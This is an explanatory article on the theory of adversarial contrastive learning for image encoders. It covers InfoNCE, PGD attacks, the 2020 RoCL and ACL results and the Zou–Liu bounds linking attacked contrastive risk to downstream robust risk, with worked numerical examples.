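# Theoretical analyses of adversarial contrastive learning

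## Contrastive pretraining, attacks and the question the theory asks

Adversarial contrastive learning trains image-recognition networks to resist deliberate tampering with their inputs, without using class labels in the main stage of training. It joins two older techniques. In contrastive learning, a network learns from unlabelled images by matching two altered copies of the same picture and telling them apart from copies of other pictures. In adversarial training, a network learns from inputs with small changes computed to make it fail. Three research groups combined the two techniques in 2020. Two of the groups reported that classifiers built on the resulting networks kept much of their accuracy under attack, even though the attacks used in pretraining were computed without class labels. Theorists have since tried to explain why.

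### Contrastive learning and InfoNCE

The method trains an encoder f, which turns an image into a feature vector, typically a list of several hundred numbers or more. A good encoder gives similar vectors to images with similar content, so a simple classifier can later learn from the vectors with few labels.

*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) described SimCLR, the method that RoCL and ACL modified in 2020 to make it robust. SimCLR creates two views of each of the N images in a batch by randomly cropping, distorting the colours and blurring. Each of the 2N views serves in turn as the anchor. Its positive is the other view of the same image, and its negatives are the remaining 2(N − 1) views in the batch. SimCLR does not select the negatives or check what they show. With 8,192 images, the largest batch size tested,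 each anchor has 16,382 negatives.

The alterations have to be fairly severe. Crops of one photograph mostly share their colours, and colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart, so an encoder trained only on crops could match views without learning much about the objects in them.

The usual loss is InfoNCE. The name comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who used it to predict later parts of a signal, such as speech, from earlier parts. Write s⁺ for the cosine similarity between the anchor's features and the positive's, and sᵢ⁻ for the similarity between the anchor's features and those of the i-th of k negatives. Then

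L = −log [ exp(s⁺/t) / ( exp(s⁺/t) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ⁻/t) ) ]

The fraction is the probability that a softmax rule would assign to the positive if it had to pick one candidate out of k + 1. The temperature t sets how sharply the rule reacts to differences in similarity. (Many papers write the temperature as τ, a letter that the theory needs for something else.)

Suppose an anchor has similarity 0.8 with its positive and similarities 0.3 and 0.1 with two negatives, and t = 0.5. The exponentials are then e^1.6 ≈ 4.95, e^0.6 ≈ 1.82 and e^0.2 ≈ 1.22. The positive's share of the total is 4.95/8.00 ≈ 0.62, and the loss is −log 0.62 ≈ 0.48. Equal shares for all three candidates would give a loss of log 3 ≈ 1.10. With t = 0.1 and the same similarities, the positive's share rises above 0.99 and the loss falls below 0.01.

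Chen and colleagues compute the similarities on the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which they discard after training. To test the encoder, they freeze it and train a linear classifier on its features. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this classifier reached 76.5% accuracy, matching a standard network (a ResNet-50) trained on labels from the start.

### Attacks and training against them

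*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image with an imperceptible, carefully computed change that alters a network's prediction. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a network that correctly labels a picture of a panda but mislabels a second picture that people can't tell apart from the first.

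A perturbation δ is "small" if its size is at most a radius ε, and the attacker may add any such δ to an image x. Papers on adversarial contrastive learning mostly measure size by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the usual radius is 8/255, or 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for a damaging δ. It starts from a random point within the allowed range and computes how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. It then moves every pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value. One step reads

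xⁱ⁺¹ = Π[ xⁱ + α · sign(∇L(xⁱ, y)) ]

where y is the correct label and Π is the cutting back. Attackers repeat the step, often between five and a hundred times.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack inside the training objective. With θ for the network's parameters, they solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

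The attacker solves the inner maximization and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, training replaces each image with the version that PGD finds and updates the network on that. PGD isn't guaranteed to reach the true maximum, since the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. Their search doesn't prove this, so any figure for robust accuracy (the share of test images still classified correctly under attack), including the 46% for their own CIFAR-10 network, holds only for the attack used to measure it.

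### Attacking without a label

The scheme above cannot run without y. Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, removed the label by letting PGD climb the contrastive loss instead. For an augmented view x with positive x⁺ and negatives x₁⁻, …, xₖ⁻, their instance-wise attack looks for

δ* = argmax over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( x + δ ; x⁺, x₁⁻, …, xₖ⁻ )

and the corresponding training problem is

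min over f of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( x + δ ; x⁺, x₁⁻, …, xₖ⁻ ) ]

In the numerical example, an attack that cut the similarity with the positive from 0.8 to 0.4 and raised the similarity with the first negative from 0.3 to 0.7 would increase the loss from 0.48 to about 1.22, which is higher than blind guessing would give. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE* (Yu, Lou and colleagues, 2022) describes the general pattern of training that developed in response to such attacks. Training adds the attacked view to the anchor's set of positives, and the encoder learns to bring that view's features back to those of the clean views.

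An instance-wise attack can succeed by making one dog's features resemble another dog's, which does not harm a dog-versus-cat classifier, whereas an attack on class labels succeeds on a photograph of a dog only if the classifier stops outputting "dog". In *Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Examples*, Ho and Vasconcelos (2020) also showed that the contrastive loss is an ordinary classification loss in which the features of the views in the batch, divided by t, take the place of a classifier's weight vectors. A classifier's weights are fairly stable during training, but these features change with every batch, so the attack's target changes too. Ho and Vasconcelos attribute to this the fact that their label-free attack lowered downstream accuracy by only 20%, much less than attacks on labels usually do.

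It is less clear how much the negatives contribute to the attack. Kim and colleagues also trained encoders against attacks that only pushed an image's features away from a target view. Robust accuracy was 40.12% when these attacks used squared distance and 9.30% when they used cosine similarity, compared with 40.27% for the full contrastive loss.

### The results of 2020

Kim and colleagues tested their method, RoCL, on CIFAR-10 by freezing the encoder, adding a linear classifier and attacking the two together at radius 8/255. All the networks in this comparison are ResNet-18s.

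| How the encoder learned | How the classifier learned | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, no attacks | Linear, on clean images | 91.25% | 0.63% |
| RoCL | Linear, on clean images | 83.71% | 40.27% |
| RoCL | Linear, on attacked images | 80.43% | 47.69% |
| Adversarial training with labels | Together with the encoder | 81.63% | 44.50% |

The second row is striking because the encoder and classifier together withstood attacks on class labels for 40% of test images, even though neither had been trained on such attacks.

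Four months later, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) presented ACL in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. Their best variant adds the contrastive loss on two clean views to the contrastive loss on two attacked views. The clean and attacked branches share all their weights except those for batch normalization, the layers that rescale signals inside the network. Jiang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on top of it with attacked images, reaching 44.22% robust accuracy. When they switched the same encoder to the normalization settings learned from clean images, robust accuracy fell to 0.28%, so the robustness depends on setting a rather small part of the network correctly.

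The encoder also served as a starting point for further adversarial training with labels. Robust accuracy reached 52.82%, compared with 49.36% from random weights and 49.97% from an encoder pretrained by plain SimCLR. Most of the gain therefore came from the attacks during pretraining, since plain SimCLR added only 0.61 points.

CLAE, which Ho and Vasconcelos introduced in the same month as ACL, uses attacked views as harder training material. They wrote that their goal was better features, not resistance to attack. With SimCLR as the base method, CLAE raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, from 53.79% to 55.52%. Later papers often list CLAE with RoCL and ACL as a robustness method, although Ho and Vasconcelos did not present it as one.

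The early robustness figures were somewhat too high. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, re-evaluated the methods on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks. RoCL scored 26.12% and ACL 37.62%, while adversarial training with labels scored about 46%. Their own method, which gradually weakens the augmentations during training and finishes with a short stage on pseudo-labels from clustering, reached 46.46%. The 2020 methods therefore did not match training with labels, but they still produced some robustness under the stronger attacks.

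Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, pointed out that all of this was empirical and that nobody had shown why robustness learned on the contrastive task should carry over to classification. It may not carry over, because the instance-wise attack does not take into account class boundaries, such as the one between cats and dogs. An encoder could keep each cat image's features stable enough to recognise that image within its batch, yet leave the features of cats and dogs so intermingled that a small perturbation moves an image across any boundary a classifier might draw.

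### The latent-class model

To prove anything about the transfer, a theory needs a link between "two views of one image" and "two images of one class". Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, had already supplied one for contrastive learning without attacks. They assume a set of latent classes, categories such as "dog" or "tree" that exist but that the learner never sees. Each class c has its own probability distribution over images. The classes may overlap, so that a photograph of a dog beside a tree can come from either. A further distribution, ρ, describes how common each class is in the unlabelled data. A training tuple then arises as follows:

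1. Draw a class c⁺ from ρ, and draw the anchor x and the positive x⁺ independently from that class.
2. Draw k more classes from ρ, without regard to c⁺, and draw one negative from each.

Step 1 is an idealisation, because in actual training the positive is a second view of the same photograph. Step 2 amounts to drawing negatives from the whole population.

The contrastive loss in this model depends on the k differences vᵢ = f(x)·f(x⁺) − f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻), where the dot is the inner product of two feature vectors. Arora and colleagues allow a hinge loss, max(0, 1 + maxᵢ(−vᵢ)), or a logistic loss, log(1 + Σᵢ exp(−vᵢ)). Apart from the base of the logarithm, the logistic loss is InfoNCE with t = 1 and inner products in place of cosine similarities.

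A downstream task consists of k + 1 distinct latent classes from pretraining, with images drawn from the same distributions, and a linear classifier has to sort the images by class. The theory relies heavily on this assumption, which means that pretraining has already drawn on every class the classifier will face. The main linear classifier in the theory is the mean classifier, whose weight vector for class c is the average feature vector of that class, μ(c). Averaging a positive's features over the class gives the same vector, which connects the contrastive loss to classification.

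The collision probability τ is the chance that two independent draws from ρ give the same class, which equals Σ ρ(c)² over all classes. It is 0.1 with ten equally common classes and 0.01 with a hundred. Jiang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in batches of 512 images, so each anchor had 1,022 negatives. On average, about a hundred of these were false negatives, or images of the anchor's own class.

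Researchers still use the model for clean training. For instance, *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) extends it to downstream images whose distribution has shifted from that of the pretraining data.

### Risks and evaluation protocols

Zou and Liu carried the model over to attacks by defining a risk, or expected loss, for each stage. The adversarial contrastive risk is the expected contrastive loss when an attacker replaces each anchor with its worst neighbour within radius ε:

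E[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( { f(x′)·(f(x⁺) − f(xᵢ⁻)) } for i = 1, …, k ) ]

The attacker perturbs only the anchor, not the positive or the negatives. The downstream robust risk is the expected classification loss when the attacker perturbs the classifier's input in the same way. It is computed with the best available linear classifier for each task and averaged over all tasks that ρ can generate. With either the hinge loss or the base-2 logistic loss, every misclassified image has a loss of at least 1. The robust risk is therefore at least as large as the robust error rate, so a low risk guarantees high robust accuracy.

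Experimenters measure robustness with several protocols, not all of which match that definition. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains a linear classifier on clean images. Kim and colleagues added a version that trains the linear classifier on attacked images. This version is the closest match to the downstream robust risk, which is also defined for a fixed f and the linear classifier that does best under attack. Adversarial fine-tuning continues to update the encoder's weights, using adversarial training with labels. Jiang and colleagues obtained their 52.82% with this protocol. Their result shows that the encoder is a useful starting point, but it is weaker evidence about inequalities that concern a fixed f.

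The frozen-encoder protocols remain in use and have some empirical support. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) trains the linear classifier adversarially on a frozen encoder. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that a network's vulnerability on ImageNet, where it was pretrained, correlates strongly with its vulnerability after linear probing on other datasets.

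### Three questions

The puzzle left by the 2020 results breaks into three parts, each with its own mathematics.

The question is whether a low adversarial contrastive risk implies a robust classifier. Both this risk and the classifier's adversarial risk are expectations over the whole population, so this part of the theory involves no training set. It requires an inequality between the two risks, and Zou and Liu proved one with constants that depend on τ. Even without attacks, a low contrastive loss alone may not guarantee good downstream performance. *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes this and adds a second quantity that must also be small, the encoder's "internal discrepancy".

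The loss on the training sample predicts the expected loss only if the difference between them, the generalization gap, is small. The gap should shrink as the number n of training tuples grows, at a rate that depends on how flexible the class of encoders is. Attacks make generalization harder. For supervised learning, earlier work that Zou and Liu cite had shown that adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. If the gap is large, an inequality between expected risks is of little use when only an encoder's training loss is known.

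A negative is wrongly chosen when it belongs to the anchor's own class, which happens with probability τ. The loss then trains the encoder to separate two images that the later classifier has to put in the same class.

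## How attacked contrastive loss bounds attacked classification loss

Zou and Liu proved that, in the latent-class model, an encoder with a low adversarial contrastive risk also has a low downstream robust risk. In the simplest case, each anchor has one negative and each downstream task has two classes. Write C(f) for the adversarial contrastive risk of an encoder f, and D(f) for its downstream robust risk. Then

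D(f) ≤ ( C(f) − τ·ℓ(0) ) / ( 1 − τ )

where τ is the collision probability and ℓ(0) is the loss at a margin of zero. The margin is the number that goes into the loss. In pretraining it is f(x)·f(x⁺) − f(x)·f(x⁻), and in classification it is the correct class's score minus the other class's score. Both the hinge loss and the base-2 logistic loss equal 1 at a margin of zero. Arora and colleagues had already proved the inequality, with the same constants, for training and testing without attacks.

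### The derivation

D(f) is hard to analyse directly because it depends on the best linear classifier for each task, and there is no general formula for that classifier. Zou and Liu therefore work with the mean classifier. The best classifier does at least as well as this particular one. If M(f) is the mean classifier's average robust risk, then

D(f) ≤ M(f)

Without attacks, replacing a trained linear classifier with a mean classifier seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Arora and colleagues trained an encoder on CIFAR-100, using the labels to draw each positive from the anchor's class, as their theoretical model requires. On two-class tasks, trained linear classifiers averaged 93.2% accuracy and mean classifiers 92.0%. Mean classifiers computed from only five labelled images per class reached 90.6%. Later work on clean training, such as *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation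 Learning* (2024), still relies on the mean classifier.

The advantage of the mean classifier is that its margin resembles the margin in pretraining. Suppose an attacked image x′ comes from class c⁺ and the other class in the task is c⁻. The margin is then f(x′)·(μ(c⁺) − μ(c⁻)), where μ(c) is the average feature vector of class c. This gives

M(f) = E[ max over x′ of ℓ( f(x′)·(μ(c⁺) − μ(c⁻)) ), given c⁺ ≠ c⁻ ]

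where x′ ranges over all images within radius ε of x. In the model, c⁺ and c⁻ are independent draws, so either class of a pair is equally likely to supply the attacked image. The formula therefore describes tasks in which both classes are equally common, a condition that Arora and colleagues state explicitly.

Pretraining compares an anchor with single images, not with class averages. Jensen's inequality deals with this difference. It holds that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values, and both losses are convex. For any fixed x′,

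ℓ( f(x′)·(μ(c⁺) − μ(c⁻)) ) ≤ E[ ℓ( f(x′)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)) ) ]

where the expectation runs over positives from c⁺ and negatives from c⁻. For example, suppose the margin against single images is 0 half the time and 4 half the time. The base-2 logistic loss is then either 1 or about 0.03, with an average of 0.51. The margin against the class averages is 2, and the loss there is only 0.18.

Since the inequality holds for every x′, it still holds when an attacker picks the x′ that makes the right-hand side largest. That attacker has to pick one perturbation to use against every positive and negative the two classes could supply. The instance-wise attack in pretraining is stronger, because it adapts x′ to the positive and negative in the tuple. The maximum of an average is at most the average of the maxima:

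max over x′ of E[ ℓ( f(x′)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)) ) ] ≤ E[ max over x′ of ℓ( f(x′)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)) ) ]

Averaging the right-hand side over anchors and classes gives C(f).

It remains to account for collisions, since C(f) includes tuples in which c⁺ and c⁻ are the same class and M(f) does not. When the classes coincide, which happens with probability τ, the difference μ(c⁺) − μ(c⁻) is the zero vector. The mean classifier's margin is then zero whatever the attacker does, and the loss is ℓ(0). When the classes differ, the expected loss is M(f). Putting the two cases together,

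(1 − τ)·M(f) + τ·ℓ(0) ≤ C(f)

Solving for M(f) and applying D(f) ≤ M(f) gives the result.

### What the bound guarantees

For example, with ten equally common classes, τ = 0.1. If the contrastive risk is 0.4 under the base-2 logistic loss (about 0.28 under InfoNCE, which uses natural logarithms), the bound is (0.4 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.33. The robust error rate never exceeds the robust risk, so the best linear classifiers misclassify at most about 33% of attacked images on average, compared with 50% for random guessing between two classes.

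With a hundred equally common classes and the same contrastive risk of 0.4, the bound is (0.4 − 0.01)/0.99 ≈ 0.39. Fewer collisions give a weaker guarantee because more of the contrastive risk can come from pairs of different classes, which a classifier will have to tell apart. With ten classes, collisions account for at least 0.1 of the risk, which leaves at most 0.3 for such pairs. With a hundred, nearly all of the 0.4 can come from them. In practice, the contrastive risk would differ between the two cases, since more frequent collisions tend to raise it.

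The proof also suggests why pretraining without labels can protect against attacks on classification. In the latent-class model, the positive is an image drawn independently from the anchor's class. An attacker who moves the anchor's features away from positives and towards negatives therefore moves them, on average, away from the anchor's class and towards another. An encoder that resists this attack also resists attacks on the mean classifier.

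The proof holds for any ε and any norm, as long as both risks allow the same perturbations. Changing ε affects the bound only through C(f), which cannot decrease as ε grows. A low contrastive risk at ε = 8/255 therefore gives no guarantee against attacks at ε = 16/255.

D(f) is also an average over tasks, so it can be low even when some tasks go badly. For example, ten classes form 45 pairs, and an average robust error of 33% could mean that attacks succeed on every image in 15 pairs and on none in the other 30.

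All this concerns expected risks, whereas training minimizes the loss on a sample. Theorem 8 of Zou and Liu therefore adds a sampling term, G, which shrinks as the number of training tuples grows. Let f̂ be the encoder with the lowest attacked loss on the training sample. With high probability, every encoder f that the network can represent satisfies

D(f̂) ≤ ( C(f) − τ·ℓ(0) + G ) / ( 1 − τ )

The f on the right can be any encoder the network can represent, so if one of them has a low contrastive risk and G is small, the trained encoder is robust. The theorem assumes that training finds the true minimum and that the attack finds the true maximum. PGD can miss the maximum, which makes the measured contrastive loss too low and may make a bound computed from it too optimistic.

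### An attacker who sees the comparison images

Zou and Liu start from a risk somewhat smaller than the contrastive risk C(f), in which the attacker knows the two classes but chooses x′ without seeing the positive or the negative. This smaller risk already gives a bound on D(f), but they use C(f), which they call its surrogate, in the theorems because it is much easier to optimize.

Estimating the smaller risk would require many positives and negatives for each anchor, all known to come from the same two classes. Unlabelled data are not sorted this way. The surrogate requires only one positive and one negative per anchor, and PGD can attack each tuple separately.

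How much the surrogate loosens the bound depends on how much the best attack varies from one tuple to the next. Suppose an anchor has two equally likely positives and an attacker has two possible perturbations. One causes a loss of 1.0 against the first positive and 0.2 against the second, and the other does the reverse. An attacker who sees the positive always causes a loss of 1.0, while one who doesn't see it causes 0.6 on average. If every anchor were like this and τ were 0.1, the bound would be 1.0 with the surrogate and 0.56 without it.

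The weaker attacker is also the more realistic model of downstream attacks. A linear classifier has fixed weights, so knowing which positive and negative samples pretraining would have used doesn't help someone attack it. Minimizing the surrogate loss therefore trains the encoder against a stronger attack than the classifier will face.

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Sharper Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, object that Zou and Liu's surrogate may overestimate the original adversarial loss and so fail to give meaningful guarantees. They present their own analysis as working directly with the original risk, but their "adversarial population risk" also takes the maximum separately for each tuple, after the positive and negatives are known. This makes it the same quantity as Zou and Liu's surrogate, so the overestimate affects both analyses. Wen and colleagues'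 improvement is in the generalization gap.

### Why a high contrastive risk proves nothing

The inequality guarantees a robust classifier when the contrastive risk is low, but a perfect classifier can still exist when that risk is high. Arora and colleagues constructed two examples of this for clean training, and both carry over to attacks if no allowed perturbation changes the features. The versions below use simple numbers, the hinge loss and two equally common classes, so τ = 0.5.

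In one version, the encoder sends every dog to the feature vector (1, 3) and every cat to (−1, 6). A linear classifier that uses only the first coordinate makes no mistakes and has a hinge loss of zero. The contrastive loss uses inner products of whole feature vectors, so it also depends on the second coordinate. When the anchor is a dog and the negative is a cat, the margin is (1, 3)·(2, −3) = −7 and the loss is 8. When the anchor is a cat and the negative is a dog, the margin is 20 and the loss is 0. The average loss over these two cases is 4. Half of all tuples are collisions, each with a loss of 1, so the contrastive risk is 2.5. This gives a bound of 4, while the true robust risk is 0.

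All of the slack in this example comes from using the mean classifier. It gives a dog a score of 10 for "dog" and 17 for "cat", so it misclassifies every dog. Its robust risk is exactly 4.

The mean classifier can also be perfect while the contrastive risk is high. Suppose half the dogs have features (1, 3) and half (1, −3), while half the cats have (−1, 3) and half (−1, −3). The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the mean classifier gets every image right with a margin of 2. But single images are far from these averages, so a dog at (1, 3) with a positive at (1, −3) and a negative at (−1, 3) has a margin of −16. Averaged over all tuples, the contrastive risk is 4.75 and the bound is 8.5. The slack here comes from Jensen's inequality, because the features vary widely within each class.

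An encoder that maps every image to the zero vector has a contrastive risk of only 1. Minimizing contrastive risk would therefore favor it over either of the encoders above, even though its features are useless. Arora and colleagues make the same point about their own examples. An encoder with a higher contrastive risk than another may thus still be more robust. The bound is useful only when the contrastive risk is low in absolute terms.

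For clean training, *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) gives both upper and lower bounds on downstream risk in terms of contrastive risk, assuming that the anchor and positive are independent given their class. Zou and Liu's theorems for attacked training give only upper bounds.

### Averaging over blocks of images

If single images are poor stand-ins for class averages, averages of several images should be better. Arora and colleagues proposed this for clean training, and Zou and Liu adapted it to attacks. Each anchor now comes with a block of b positives from its own class and a block of b negatives from one other randomly drawn class. The loss compares the anchor with the two block averages:

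C_b(f) = E[ max over x′ of ℓ( f(x′)·( (1/b)·Σᵢ f(xᵢ⁺) − (1/b)·Σᵢ f(xᵢ⁻) ) ) ]

Theorem 10 states that

D(f) ≤ ( C_b(f) − τ·ℓ(0) ) / ( 1 − τ ) ≤ ( C(f) − τ·ℓ(0) ) / ( 1 − τ )

The block risk gives a valid bound at least as tight as the one from pairs. The right-hand inequality comes from applying Jensen's inequality to the b pairs in a block. The margin against the block averages is the average of b single-image margins, so the loss at that margin is at most the average of the b single-image losses.

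The earlier example, in which each single-image margin was 0 or 4 with equal probability, shows how quickly this helps. If the margins in a block are independent of each other, the expected base-2 logistic loss for a fixed x′ falls as follows:

| Block size b | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.21 |
| Exact class averages | 0.18 |

Blocks also reduce the gap the surrogate introduces. An attacker who sees the average of ten positives learns less about each one, and so has less to exploit. As b grows, the block averages approach the class averages and the bound approaches M(f), the mean classifier's robust risk. The only remaining slack is then the difference between the mean classifier and the best one.

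Zou and Liu tested blocks of 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 images on CIFAR-10. Their network had two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, making it much shallower than the ResNet-18s in the 2020 experiments. They computed the mean classifier from the labelled training images, then attacked it with PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method at radii of 0.01 and 0.02. Their graphs show higher robust accuracy for larger blocks, and they found the same on CIFAR-100.

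Both results agree with Theorem 10, but they are fairly weak evidence for it. A tighter upper bound doesn't have to produce a better encoder. Larger blocks also put more images in each tuple (21 instead of three for blocks of ten), and averaging makes each training step less noisy. Either of these changes could improve accuracy even if the bound were irrelevant.

The accuracies are also hard to compare with those from 2020. A radius of 0.02 is about 5/255 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, well below the usual 8/255. In a related experiment with the same architecture and no regularizer, robust accuracy under PGD at radius 0.01 was 67.67% on CIFAR-10 and 78.49% on CIFAR-100. A network this small is unlikely to score 78% when choosing among a hundred classes, so the test tasks probably had only a few classes each.

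The clean experiments of Arora and colleagues better show the size of the effect. On two-class tasks from CIFAR-100, accuracy was 88.1% with blocks of two, 89.6% with blocks of five and 89.7% with blocks of ten. On sentences from 3,029 Wikipedia articles, with each article treated as a class, the figures were 96.6%, 97.5% and 97.7%. In both cases, most of the gain came by blocks of five, much as the example above would suggest.

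### Several negatives

Practical methods use far more than one negative. Zou and Liu extend the inequality to k negatives in Theorem 16, which requires a further condition on the loss. When the k margins are divided into two groups, which may overlap, the loss on either group must be at most the loss on all k margins, and the loss on all k must be at most the sum of the losses on the two groups. The hinge and logistic losses both satisfy this condition. For the logistic loss, the second requirement holds because 1 + a + b ≤ (1 + a)(1 + b) for non-negative a and b.

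The downstream tasks also change. To form a task, we draw a class for the anchor and k classes for the negatives, keeping only draws in which no negative shares the anchor's class. The task consists of the distinct classes in the draw, and there may be fewer than k + 1 of them because two negatives can come from the same class. D_k(f) denotes the average robust risk over these tasks.

As before, the proof first replaces single images with class averages. It then uses the fact that dropping margins never raises the loss. If no negative shares the anchor's class, the proof drops repeated classes, which leaves the mean classifier's loss on the task. If N negatives share the anchor's class, the proof drops all the others. The N remaining margins are zero, so the loss is ℓ_N(0), the loss on N zeros. This is 1 for the hinge loss and log₂(1 + N) for the base-2 logistic loss.

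When there are finitely many classes, all with positive probability, the expected risks satisfy

D_k(f) ≤ α·C(f) − β

α = [ 1 / (1 − τ_k) ] · max over tasks T of [ p_max(T) / ρ⁺_min(T) ]

β = α · τ_k · E[ ℓ_N(0), given N ≥ 1 ]

Here τ_k is the probability that at least one of the k negatives shares the anchor's class, and p_max(T) is the largest share of any class in task T. ρ⁺_min(T) is the lowest frequency with which any class in T supplies the anchor, among all the draws that produce T. Theorem 16 itself is about the trained encoder, and adds the sampling term G to C(f) before multiplying by α.

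If all classes are equally common, both in pretraining and within each task, the ratio p_max/ρ⁺_min equals 1 and α is just 1/(1 − τ_k). Even then, α grows exponentially with the number of negatives:

| Negatives k | τ_k, ten classes | α, ten classes | τ_k, hundred classes | α, hundred classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.11 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 2.87 | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.99997 | about 37,600 | 0.63 | 2.73 |
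| 1,022 | almost exactly 1 | about 6 × 10⁴⁶ | 0.99997 | about 28,900 |

The last row uses the number of negatives that Jiang and colleagues had in each batch. The bound can still be useful when α is large, because β grows with it. For balanced classes and the hinge loss, the bound simplifies to (C(f) − τ_k)/(1 − τ_k), the formula for one negative with τ_k in place of τ. But C(f) can never be lower than τ_k, and an encoder that maps everything to zero has C(f) = 1. With ten classes and a hundred negatives, the useful range of C(f) is therefore between 0.99997 and 1. If an encoder's features vary within a class, its C(f) would probably exceed 1, because false negatives then add more than the minimum to the loss. The theorem still holds, but it gives no usable guarantee for CIFAR-10 with batches of the usual size.

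Unequal class frequencies weaken the bound further when k is greater than 1. Consider a task made up of two classes, one twice as common as the other. With ten negatives, a draw produces this task only if the anchor comes from one class and all ten negatives come from the other. Such a draw is 512 times as likely to take its anchor from the rarer class as from the common one, so the contrastive risk contains very little information about attacked images of the common class in this task. If the task itself is balanced, the ratio p_max/ρ⁺_min is about 257, and α is at least that many times larger than in the balanced case. With one negative the problem doesn't arise, since either class is equally likely to supply the anchor.

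Taking the maximum over tasks is pessimistic because the worst task may be very rare. In their appendix, Zou and Liu prove a more general version of the theorem that instead bounds a weighted average of the task risks, with weights ρ⁺_min(T)/p_max(T), and also allows infinitely many classes. However, tasks with small weights can have high robust risk without much effect on the average.

A bound on D_k(f) also does not directly bound the loss on tasks with exactly k + 1 classes. Zou and Liu get that bound by dividing by p, the probability that a draw used to form a task contains k + 1 distinct classes. This probability is close to 1 when there are many more classes than negatives and the classes are about equally common. But classification among all ten classes of CIFAR-10 requires k = 9, so the nine negatives must include each of the nine remaining classes exactly once. This gives p = 9!/9⁹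 ≈ 0.0009, and dividing by p multiplies the bound by about 1,070.

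## Where the assumptions differ from actual training

To derive their inequality, Zou and Liu assume that the positive is a fresh image from the anchor's class, that the attacker perturbs only the anchor, and that the encoder stays frozen while a linear classifier is trained on top of it. Most experiments violate at least one of these assumptions.

### Two views of one photograph

The proof of the inequality relies on independent positives, whose features average to the class mean. An encoder that brings anchors close to such positives also brings them close to their class means. This can fail badly when the positive is a second view of the anchor's own photograph. Suppose the average similarity is 0.9 between two views of one dog photograph but 0.3 between views of different dog photographs. Pretraining measures the 0.9, but the mean classifier's score for "dog" is only about 0.3.

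*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* gives an extreme example in which an encoder maps all views of one photograph to the same feature vector and scatters the vectors of different photographs at random over a sphere. Its contrastive loss is as low as possible, yet a classifier built on it does hardly better than chance. The example carries over to attacks if no allowed perturbation can turn a view of one photograph into a view of another. The encoder can then map every attacked view of a photograph to that photograph's vector, which also minimizes the adversarial contrastive loss. When positives are views of the same photograph, as in actual training, a low adversarial contrastive risk therefore does not guarantee a robust classifier, and any guarantee must also take the augmentations into account.

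### Linking images through shared views

Instead of independence, the overlap theory assumes that augmentation links the images of a class through shared views. For example, two photographs of different cars can both yield a crop that shows little more than a tyre. Training pulls each photograph's other views towards that crop, and so pulls the two photographs together. The theory represents this as a graph in which each image is a node and an edge joins two images if some augmentation of one equals some augmentation of the other. It requires only that a chain of edges connects any two images of a class, so they don't all need to share views directly.

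The resulting bounds apply to clean training with equally common classes and features of length 1. They use versions of the two losses that average over candidates instead of summing:

L(f) = E[ −log( exp(f(x)·f(x⁺)) / ( (1/k)·Σᵢ exp(f(x)·f(xᵢ⁻)) ) ) ]

H(f) = E[ −log( exp(f(x)·μ(y)) / ( (1/K)·Σ_c exp(f(x)·μ(c)) ) ) ]

L is the contrastive loss with k negatives, and H is the mean classifier's loss over K classes, where y is the correct one. Let Δ be the largest distance between the features of two views of one image, R the largest radius of any class's graph (the number of steps needed to reach every image from the most central one), and q the probability that two views in a positive pair belong to different classes. Then

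L(f) − (2 + RΔ/2)·RΔ − 4√q − e/√k ≤ H(f) ≤ L(f) + 2RΔ + 4√q + e/√k

The product RΔ appears because each step along a chain can change the features by up to about Δ, so a short chain of well-aligned images keeps a class compact. The term for the number of negatives shrinks as k grows, even though many negatives are false.

The guarantee is still loose at realistic values. With 1,022 negatives, e/√k is about 0.09. If 1% of positive pairs cross classes, 4√q is 0.4. A radius of 2 and a Δ of 0.1 add another 0.4, bringing the total to about 0.89. L can't fall below −1, so the best possible guarantee is H ≤ −0.11. For comparison, H is 0 for an encoder that gives every image the same features and about −0.93 for one that sends ten classes to ten evenly spaced points.

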